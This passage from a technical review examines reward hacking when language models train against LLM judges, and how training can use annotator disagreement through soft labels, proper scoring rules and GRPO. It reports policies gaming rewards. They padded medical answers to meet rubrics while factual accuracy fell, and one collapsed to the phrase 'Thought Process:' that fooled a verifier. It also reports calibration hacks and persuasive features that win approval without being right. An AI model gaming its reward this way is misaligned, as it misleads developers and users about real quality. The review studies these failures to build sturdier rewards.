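The level of this rate is hard to interpret. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10 percent of medical criteria, by the panel's standard. But if a judge's verdict on a criterion is uncertain, it may change from rejection to credit between checks even when the policy has learned nothing, and every such change counts as a new credit.

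Even the rise could come from slower real learning rather than more undeserved credits. Suppose the policy gains 100 deserved and 64 undeserved credits in an early period, so that 39 percent are undeserved. If it gains only 34 deserved credits and another 64 undeserved ones in a later period, the rate rises to 65 percent.

That explanation doesn't fully account for other measurements. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. On the medical prompts, the reward calculated from the panel's judgments for the same run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores rose further and then held steady. Random reversals would not keep raising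 the training reward while the other two scores fell, so undeserved credits must have been accumulating. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the researchers ran each setup only once.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

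### The measure leaves out contested criteria

A credit counts as undeserved only if all three panel judges reject it. If two reject it and one accepts it, the credit counts only in the denominator, just like a credit that all three accept. The researchers chose this rule to keep their estimate conservative, but it means the measure can't show whether the policy was exploiting contested criteria.

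The panel probably split fairly often. On responses written before training, each panel member agreed with the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. If those figures cover only criteria on which the other two agreed with each other, the three judges split on about one criterion in ten. The share could be higher among new credits, since a small change in a response is most likely to earn credit from the judge on a borderline criterion. Reporting how many new credits divided the panel, and whether that number grew during training, would help show whether splits were more common there.

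The panel is also an uncertain standard. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 pairs of a response and a criterion in each subject as pass or fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. Because the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, the panel isn't clearly the one to trust when the two disagree. Part of the strong judge's exploitation rate of 15 to 28 percent may reflect the panel's mistakes or criteria that are open to interpretation.

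An AI model sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35 percent, the response implied something that the criterion required it to state, or left out required support. In the other 29 percent, it covered a related idea or only the general topic. The grading instructions require every part of a criterion to be met, so the first kind is a clear mistake by the judge. Whether implying something counts as stating it is more open to interpretation, even if the three panel judges read the criterion the same way.

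The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly identical for both and barely changed during training. This suggests that the policy produced more and more of the loose matches that both judges tended to accept, rather than discovering a single trick like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments.

### The same judges without the rubric

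Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better response. They asked the panel to compare the original model's responses with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4 percent.

After training, the model's responses were almost three times as long. When the judges rated responses without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but conciseness fell from 5.7 to 2.8, factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. The rubrics made this outcome likely, because 90 percent of their weight rewarded a response for containing something and only 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. A response could earn credit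 for each added claim and would usually lose none if the claim was false or irrelevant.

However, the judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral. They had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors one side of a common disagreement about length. Length was the most common reason that annotators disagreed in the preference data Zhang and colleagues examined, so some readers might have preferred the longer responses. The decline in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

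This experiment also shows that agreement between judges can mean little. On 255 of the 500 prompts, the three judges were unanimous both with the rubric and without it. On 195 of those 255, they all preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original when they did not. A developer checking only for disagreement within the panel would have missed this conflict, which appears only when the judgments made with the rubric are compared with those made without it.

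### Choosing a judge when several ratings are reasonable

Developers usually choose a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines a weakness of this practice. When a question can be read in several ways, a person may consider more than one rating reasonable. The usual instructions force that person to choose one, so a judge that chooses another of them scores lower. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for a "response set" of every rating they consider reasonable.

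Suppose two judges rate 200 responses as harmful or acceptable. In 100 clear cases, only one rating is reasonable. In the other 100, which are ambiguous, either rating is reasonable, but people who have to choose say "harmful". Judge X gets 95 of the clear cases right and calls all the ambiguous ones acceptable. Judge Y gets only 80 of the clear cases right and calls all the ambiguous ones harmful.

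| Human ratings used for comparison | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per response | 47.5% | 90% |
| All reasonable ratings | 97.5% | 90% |

Forced choice selects judge Y, even though it makes four times as many clear mistakes as judge X. Judge X merely resolves the ambiguous cases differently from the human raters.

In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed 31 percent worse, in the worst case, than judges chosen using response sets. The experiments did not use the judges to train a policy. Still, a developer who picked judge Y would do so because of the contested items, and would give a policy more clear mistakes to exploit. The experts' pass-or-fail marks in the rubric study are also forced choices, so the small differences between judges there may partly reflect how each judge resolves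 ambiguous criteria.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses to a prompt, and a judge scores each one with some error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be 1.77 points too high on average. Choosing that response looks like an improvement but gains nothing, because all 16 are equally good. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the highest score would be 3.53 points too high. Noisier scoring therefore lets the reward rise further without any gain in quality.

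This happens only if the errors differ between responses. If a judge gives every response to a prompt 2 extra points, the winner's score rises by 2 but the same response wins. GRPO also removes this constant error when it subtracts the group's average reward.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit on this inflation. If a search picks the highest-scoring of K responses, then

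average inflation of the winner's score ≤ b + √(2v ln K)

where b is the constant error on that prompt and v is the variance of the errors that differ between responses. The limit requires that large errors be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The table sets b to 0 and v to 1 and compares the limit with the actual inflation for equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors.

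| Responses (K) | Average inflation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 |

Inflation grows slowly as the search covers more responses. Its limit is proportional to the square root of ln K, where K is the number of responses, so going from 16 responses to 256 raises the limit by only 41 percent.

When responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects higher quality. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 16 scores 2.50 points above average, but its quality is only 1.25 points above average. The best of the 16 is 1.77 points above average in quality, so scoring errors lower the quality of the selected response by about half a point. Afrin and Shihab show that this loss averages at most twice √(2v ln K).

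In this example, searching harder still improves the responses, though by less than the scores suggest, so the example can't explain why quality fell late in training in the rubric experiment. That decline requires the policy to change what it writes. Reinforcement learning can make a feature that attracts undeserved reward more common in every response, whereas a search can only choose among the responses it gets. Afrin and Shihab say that their limit covers a policy that changes during training only if the errors remain within the assumed range.

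### What averaging removes and what disagreement shows

Now suppose that J judges score each response and the reward is their average. Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a shared part, which they call common-mode error, and a part specific to that judge. If every judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the error in the average = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

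average disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The second formula also assumes that no judge is consistently more generous than the others on a given prompt.

A search can exploit the first quantity, which replaces v in the limit above. Averaging reduces the judge-specific part but not the shared part. Disagreement reflects only the judge-specific part, because an error that adds 3 points to every judge's score doesn't change the differences between the scores.

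The two quantities always add up to σ². So if each judge's accuracy stays the same, more disagreement leaves less error for a search to exploit. The table shows this for nine judges and 16 equally good responses, with σ = 1.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Average disagreement | Inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.69 |
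| 1 | 0 | 1.77 |

When the errors are identical, nine judges agree perfectly and offer no more protection than one.

Disagreement can also rise because the judges become less accurate. If the judge-specific variance in the second row doubles and the shared part stays the same, disagreement doubles to 1.08, but inflation also rises, from 1.19 to 1.28. So a developer who sees more disagreement can't tell whether there is now more or less to exploit without knowing how each judge's accuracy changed.

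The judges' scores alone can't supply that information. If three judges all give a response 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and all three judges overrated it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores can distinguish these cases without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the judges' errors.

Their model assumes that each response has one true quality. On a contested item, this true quality could be the average rating in the whole population of annotators. An annotator's personal taste then counts as judge-specific error. Averaging over many randomly chosen annotators would cancel most of this error, but a reward based on a single annotator keeps all of it.

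### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often summarize shared error as a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Source | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 2.6 |
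| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |

More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ. In *SynthAVE*, which tested judges on product data for online shops, the average correlation was 0.36, so a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than 2.8 votes. Mixing model families helped only somewhat, as the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. The panel still did better than any of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that shared errors remained across different model families, prompts and training seeds.

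In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Unanimous approval is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. A policy that finds a response that all nine judges wrongly approve earns full reward for it.

Contested answer keys could make judges look less independent than they are. Competent people might split 6 to 4 on an item. If the key lists A and all nine judges answer B, the calculation counts nine identical errors. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for numerical scores. When researchers measure every judge against one noisy standard, the noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, but it doesn't change how much the judges disagree with each other. A second standard with independent errors would correct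 for this. In the nine-judge study, about half of the judges' mistaken labels on the 51 items came from answering "contradiction" too often. That could reflect a shared bias, debatable labels in the key, or both.

### Eight votes from one judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against votes that share the same errors. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model solving mathematics problems, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge assessed each solution eight times without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favor.

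The policy still learned to hack this reward. Its accuracy on new problems first rose to about 73 percent, then fell as the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with whether the answers were correct. Asking one judge eight times cancels the randomness in its verdicts, but it doesn't remove the mistakes the judge makes consistently.

Adding a critic worked better. The same model also learned to write short critiques arguing that the solution was wrong, and the judge read the critique before deciding. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

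In early experiments with no word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words.

### Does disagreement mark what a policy can exploit?

Disagreement between judges does mark some of what a policy can exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, most responses on which verifiers disagreed were incorrect, which suggests that judges accept responses too readily. They also describe attacks in which the response is only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 14.6 percent, so a panel containing both would often split on them. When one policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". A second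 judge that was harder to fool could have exposed this quickly, and dropping responses on which judges disagree would remove some of the reward for such tricks.

With nine judges and an averaged reward, fooling one judge earns a ninth of the reward and fooling all nine earns the full amount, so training favors tricks that work on every judge. Disagreement among the judges could then shrink as hacking gets worse, as with annotators who are all fooled. This is an inference from how the reward works, since none of these experiments tracked disagreement within a panel while a policy trained against it.

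The first section raised the question of whether disagreement matters even when label quality is held constant. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the answer depends on which accuracy is held constant. If each judge's accuracy is fixed, more disagreement leaves a search with less to exploit. Disagreement makes no difference if the accuracy of the averaged reward is fixed, because the limit on inflation depends only on the variance of the error in that average.

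Among the experiments described here, their simulation comes closest to a direct test. It held each judge's error variance fixed and varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9, the number of judges from one to eight, and the number of responses from two to 32. Inflation stayed within the predicted limits in all 120 combinations. But the simulated errors were normally distributed by design, so this checks the mathematics and doesn't show that real judges behave the same way. The simulation also picked winners from fixed sets of responses and did not train a policy.

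During training, a policy can learn to exploit a predictable error repeatedly, as it did with the trigger words. If the errors in two rewards have the same variance, a single round of selection may inflate both rewards by the same amount, even when only one reward's errors follow a pattern. Researchers could test whether disagreement creates such patterns by training copies of a policy against two rewards with the same error rate, one with errors on contested items and the other with errors on settled items.

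Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models on 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 attempted solutions from a very small model. Averaging the five models' scores picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model, and the chosen solution's score was less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked clearly better solutions than the plain average. The small model rarely solved a problem, so these differences are based on few correct solutions.

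Measuring the errors is harder without an answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models that could serve as the standard of quality. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other. The measured amount of reward hacking on such prompts therefore depends on which model is used as the standard.

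## Training on the whole distribution of labels

When competent people disagree about an answer, a developer can train the model to predict how their answers split. The target for the 6 to 4 item is 60 percent A and 40 percent B. Researchers first tried this in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce labels, and have recently extended it to reinforcement learning.

### Soft labels in supervised learning

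If a share p_k of the annotators chose label k, and the model gives that label the probability q_k, the soft-label loss on the item is

loss = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

With two labels, this loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model trained on every vote. On the 6 to 4 item, it is therefore lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60 percent. A hard label of A pushes that probability toward 100 percent.

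The case for soft labels depends on disagreement being more than noise. Aroyo and Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that there is often no single correct label and that disagreement contains information. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski supported this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), where annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another kept disagreeing as the number of ratings grew.

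Two datasets have enough labels per item to train on the whole distribution. ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal released in 2020, has 100 labels for each pair of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes economists who tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the second states that they tired of both. Of the annotators, 45 percent thought the second sentence followed from the first, 38 percent thought it contradicted the first, and 17 percent chose neither. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Peterson and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2019, found that training on these labels made image classifiers more robust.

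Uma and colleagues surveyed this kind of work in *Learning from Disagreement* (2021). *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey as evidence that models trained on soft labels outperform models trained on aggregated hard labels.

How much soft labels outperform majority labels depends on the measure. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on top of existing text and image models, using either soft labels or majority labels. The table shows the classifiers' average divergence from the annotators' distribution (lower is better) and how often their top choice matched the majority label.

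| Dataset | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels | Fall | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (a subset with more disagreement) | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Singh and colleagues give the average fall in divergence as 32 percent, but in their own figures the fall is that large only on the photographs, and the three falls average 20 percent. The improvement is still statistically clear on every dataset, with no significant loss of accuracy.

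### Soft labels or one vote at a time?

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested whether the model needs to see the soft label. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, either with soft labels or with one hard label per photograph, redrawn from its votes before each pass through the data.

The two methods have the same loss on average. With a soft label, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is q − p. With a sampled label y, it is q − e_y, where e_y is 1 for the drawn label and 0 for the others. Since e_y averages to p, sampling only adds variance:

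average of ‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − Σ_k p_k²

The extra term, 1 − Σ_k p_k², is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.48 for the item whose labels split 6 to 4, so the added noise is concentrated on contested items.

This noise did not raise the loss on new photographs. With all the votes, the loss was 0.505 for sampled labels and 0.510 for soft labels, compared with 0.728 for majority voting. With only five simulated votes per photograph, sampled labels did slightly better than soft ones (0.560 against 0.586). Sampled labels also did better in similar tests with other numbers of votes, though no single difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

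Drawing new labels less often increased the loss, which rose from 0.503 to 0.669 when each sampled label stayed fixed for 50 of the 200 passes. A preference dataset with one annotator per item is a more extreme case, because its labels never change.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both use one randomly drawn annotator's vote at a time here, but their results differ because they score different things. The supervised loss depends on the probability the model gave to the drawn label, on a logarithmic scale that heavily penalizes false certainty. The reward depends only on whether the answer matched the vote, so the policy learns to answer A every time.

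### Can a model learn the spread from text?

Ni and colleagues trained two small text classifiers on annotators' vote shares and compared them with language models given only instructions and at most a few examples. On hate speech, the better classifier's predicted disagreement correlated at 0.55 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best language model.

On HelpSteer2's comparisons of chatbot responses, neither classifier's correlation exceeded 0.02. Yet on the strongly contested items, the classifiers' predictions were closer to the annotators' shares than any language model's, with average distances of 0.09 and 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the closest language model. The classifiers had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for most pairs. A test on contested items alone can therefore favor a model that treats every item as contested.

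### How much can five annotators reveal?

Few datasets have 100 labels per item. The three that Muscato and colleagues used, on hate speech, offensive language and abuse of chatbots, have three to eight.

If 60 percent of the whole population would choose A, the share who choose A among n randomly drawn annotators has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

If 60 percent of all annotators would prefer A to B, the share preferring A in a random sample has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100. Five annotators would split 3 to 2 in favor of A only 35 percent of the time. A majority would favor B 32 percent of the time, and the vote would be unanimous 9 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is 15 to 95 percent after a 3 to 2 vote for A, and 50 to 70 percent after a 60 to 40 vote among 100 annotators.

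Small panels also understate disagreement. Two people drawn at random from this population would disagree 48 percent of the time, but calculating that rate from the vote shares of five annotators gives only 38 percent on average.

As with a single annotator's labels, these errors largely cancel out if the model learns from many similar items, but not if it memorizes each one.

### Rewarding a stated probability

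In reinforcement learning, the policy can write down a probability for the reward function to score. Suppose it states a probability t for A, and one randomly drawn annotator then votes. Let a be 1 if the vote is for A and 0 if it is for B. The Brier score, used as a reward, is −(t − a)², and its average on the 6 to 4 item is

−0.6(1 − t)² − 0.4t² = −0.24 − (t − 0.6)²

The logarithmic score is the log of the probability the policy gave the annotator's choice, and it averages 0.6 ln t + 0.4 ln(1 − t). Both scores are proper scoring rules, and their averages are highest at t = 0.6. The table compares them with a reward for matching the annotator. The percentage is how often the policy answers A.

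| Probability of A | Reward for matching | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.52 | **−0.24** | **−0.67** |
| 80% | 0.56 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| 100% | **0.60** | −0.40 | −∞ |

Asking the policy for a probability isn't enough by itself. If the reward were the probability the policy stated for the annotator's choice, the average reward would be the same as the average reward for matching, so the policy would again do best by stating 100 percent for the most common label.

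*SanSi* (2026) corrects the reward for matching differently, by subtracting the probability the model gave to the answer it chose. Suppose the model answers A 80 percent of the time on the 6 to 4 item. An A response then earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average and a B response earns 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so training shifts the model toward B. Once the model answers A 60 percent of the time, both responses earn zero on average and the shift stops. *SanSi* shows that, on average, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score.

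With this reward, the model would give each answer as often as the annotators did. In three training runs, the method was about as accurate as supervised training, and its probabilities were better calibrated each time. But the model in *SanSi* chooses from listed options and has a probability for each. A language model that reasons at length before answering would have to estimate how often it gives each answer, for example by sampling repeatedly.

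### Adding confidence to a right-or-wrong reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to RLVR. The policy gives an answer and a confidence c that the answer is correct, and its reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability p of matching, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p².

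If a randomly drawn annotator supplies the answer key for the 6 to 4 item, answering A with 60 percent confidence earns an average reward of 0.36. Answering A with full confidence earns 0.20, and answering B with 40 percent confidence earns 0.16. The best policy still answers A every time, but its stated confidence now reflects the four in ten people who would disagree.

The correctness term stops a policy from earning a perfect score by writing an answer that nobody would accept and stating 0 percent confidence, which the Brier score alone would allow. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, are open to this hack. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports confidence reward hacking on practical datasets even when training rewards correctness and calibration together, so adding a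 correctness term doesn't make every calibration reward safe.

The logarithmic score fails in the same way, even with the correctness term. On the 6 to 4 item, an honest A response would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence would earn 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of matching the label. The honest answer earns more on an item where 90 percent of annotators agree, so the flaw affects only contested items and questions the policy finds hard.

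In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the Brier reward greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. With ordinary RLVR, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 and accuracy was 63.0 percent. With the Brier reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1 percent. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.46 with ordinary RLVR and 0.21 with the Brier reward.

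*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence separately from the answer, so that improving one does not directly change the other.

This work used a single answer key per question, so the policy learned to predict whether it would match the key, not how people would split. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item that also splits 60 to 40. A model that gives the majority label with 100 percent confidence has no calibration error on that item, but it captures none of the disagreement. The combined reward also ignores the disagreement if the key for the 6 to 4 item is always A, because full confidence in A then earns the maximum reward of 1. The policy can learn to say 60 percent only if the keys vary as annotators do, across similar items or repeated draws.

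Even then, a user can't tell from the confidence score whether people disagree or the model is unsure of the facts. On a question with more than two answers, a single score also doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on this reward to train models to reason about a whole distribution of answers.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

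A proper scoring rule no longer serves its purpose if the training algorithm rescales the rewards in the wrong way. Suppose two responses to the 6 to 4 item assign label A probabilities of 60 and 80 percent, and both Brier scores are calculated against the same annotator's vote.

| Annotator's vote | Score for stating 60% | Score for stating 80% | Advantage of stating 80%, no division | Advantage of stating 80%, with division |
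|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60% of the time) | −0.16 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +1 |
| B (40% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.20 |

The response that states 80 percent should have a negative average advantage, and it does when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Dividing makes a large loss count the same as a small gain. Training then favors the bolder response because it scores higher more often, so in this group of two the proper score again works like a majority vote. Larger groups keep more information about the size of a loss.

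*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias for GRPO and finds that removing the division leaves the updates approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026) tests for the bias by training copies of one language model, with and without the division, to forecast real events, whose outcomes take the place of the annotator's vote. Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, the division made the probabilities too extreme but barely changed how often the top forecast was right.

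*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation for this reason, and Damani and colleagues did the same. Developers can also avoid the problem by scoring each response against all the votes. In the example, the response that states 60 percent would then always score −0.24 and the other −0.28. Dividing by the standard deviation would not change which one training favors.

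### Rewarding a match to the annotators

*SHALA-LLM* uses all the votes at once. The policy writes a probability for every possible label, and the reward is

r = H · [1 − D(p̂, p)]

Here p̂ is the stated distribution, p is the annotators' distribution, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The weight H measures disagreement as the entropy of the annotators' labels divided by its maximum:

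H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k / ln C

where C is the number of possible labels. H is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.97 for the 6 to 4 item. On that item, stating 60 percent for A earns 0.97, and stating 100 percent earns about 0.50.

This reward depends on having several annotators per item. Suppose the distance compared the policy's statement with one random annotator at a time, and the weight were dropped because it would be zero for a single vote. If 60 percent of annotators chose a label, stating 100 percent for it would then earn 0.60 on average, while stating 60 percent would earn only 0.46. Under the Brier score, stating 60 percent would still earn the highest average reward.

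The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with GRPO, sampling four responses per prompt. They used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, 12,955 emotional speech clips from MSP-Podcast and 6,567 Reddit comments from GoEmotions. For comparison, they trained the same model with two other rewards, one equal to the probability it gave to the majority label and the other their own reward without the weight H. Accuracy in the table is how often the model's top label matched the annotators' top label.

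| Reward | ChaosNLI accuracy | ChaosNLI distance | MSP-Podcast distance | GoEmotions distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.3% | 0.375 | 0.640 | 0.681 |
| Probability of the majority label | 69.9% | 0.477 | 0.580 | 0.542 |
| Match to the annotators, no weight | 73.6% | 0.192 | 0.550 | 0.449 |
| Match to the annotators, weighted | 76.8% | 0.181 | 0.544 | 0.465 |

On ChaosNLI, rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved its stated probabilities further from the distribution of annotators' labels. Rewarding a match to that distribution improved both accuracy and the stated probabilities. The harm from training on majority labels was concentrated on contested items. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, this training lowered the model's score from 0.84 to 0.69 on the items with the most disagreement, while the trained model scored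 0.97 on items with little disagreement.

This is more direct evidence than the earlier comparison between finished reasoning models, because the model, data and algorithm were the same and only the reward differed. It shows that reinforcement learning on a single label can teach a model to express false certainty about contested items. Whether that is reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted.

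The two emotion datasets were exceptions. Rewarding the majority label on them brought the model closer to the annotators than it had been before training. The untrained model was so far off that learning the most common emotion was probably enough to help.

*SHALA-LLM* also did not beat every earlier method. On the ChaosNLI pairs from image captions, one earlier system reached a distance of 0.181, compared with 0.191 for *SHALA-LLM*. Another reached 0.285 on MSP-Podcast, compared with 0.544 for *SHALA-LLM*. These systems used different models and setups, so the comparisons are rough. Each *SHALA-LLM* result comes from a single training run.

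Before training, the model was certain that the two sentences about economists contradicted each other. Afterward, it described several valid readings and gave 20 percent to "follows", 50 percent to "neither" and 30 percent to "contradicts". This is much closer to the annotators' split of 45, 17 and 38 percent, but the model gave the most weight to the label they chose least often.

### Does the disagreement weight do anything?

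The weight H is meant to make contested items count for more in training. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If s_i is the unweighted reward of response i, s̄ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the advantage is

(H s_i − H s̄) / (Hσ + ε) = (s_i − s̄) / (σ + ε/H)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the weight cancels. An item with H = 0.9 therefore gets practically the same updates as one with H = 0.3.

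In practice, the weight is a filter that drops unanimous items. H is zero for these items, so all their rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Nearly unanimous items are only slightly affected. If one annotator in 100 dissents on a ChaosNLI item, H is about 0.05. With ε = 0.0001, ε/H is 0.002, which changes the advantages noticeably only when the four responses earn almost identical rewards.

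The appendix of *SHALA-LLM* repeats the formula with the division and doesn't discuss the cancellation. The main text attributes the gains over the unweighted version to the extra influence of ambiguous items, but the results fit that explanation poorly. At most 12 percent of ChaosNLI items could be unanimous, so the weight should have made little difference, yet accuracy rose by 3.2 points, or about 20 test items. Unless the code departs from the published formula, chance differences between single runs could explain that gain. In GoEmotions, 22 percent of the items were unanimous, and dropping them slightly increased the distance from the annotators but improved the average score across emotions.

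The main result doesn't depend on the weight, because the unweighted reward produced most of the improvement. Removing the division would let the weight work as intended.

### What a policy can still game

A reward for matching the annotators' labels also rewards the policy for predicting their mistakes. If nine in ten annotators mistake an ironic comment for an angry one, the highest-scoring response gives "angry" a probability of 90 percent, even if the writer was joking. A policy that learned such errors perfectly would be no more certain than the annotators' votes justify, so neither the Brier score nor *SHALA-LLM*'s reward would reveal the errors. Latent-truth models can remove some independent mistakes from the votes before training, but not mistakes that most annotators share.

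If the developer then used the policy's predictions to score another model, that model could learn to exploit these biases to raise its predicted approval, much as a policy exploits a reward model.

Adding a calibration term also doesn't remove the incentive to persuade. Under a reward for matching, a feature that persuades seven in ten annotators, such as a confident tone, earns 0.10 more than an honest A on the 6 to 4 item. Under the combined reward from Damani and colleagues, a policy that correctly predicts its chance of acceptance earns 0.7², or 0.49, with the feature and 0.36 without it, so the advantage grows to 0.13. The policy would accurately report the chance that people will approve of its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right.

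A policy can also state the correct split of labels when asked and ignore it in its other answers. *SHALA-LLM* rewards only the list of probabilities and didn't test whether training changed the model's ordinary answers.

Ni and colleagues compared the label distributions that models stated to the label frequencies in ten sampled answers. On strongly contested items, the stated distribution was closer to the annotators' distribution in 118 of 120 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the prompts for sampled answers, which asked for the most likely human label. But the comparison shows that a model can describe a split among annotators that doesn't appear in its sampled answers.

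Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar ones, which means the model was still overconfident on those.

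## Rewards that discount, drop or leave open contested items

Scoring a stated distribution requires several labels per item and a policy that states probabilities. If the policy writes ordinary answers, a developer can still lower the reward on contested items, leave them out of training, accept more than one answer, or reward the policy for declining to answer. Each option changes what the policy can gain on the 6 to 4 item, and some create new ways to game the reward.

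### Subtracting the spread

The simplest discount subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the average reward:

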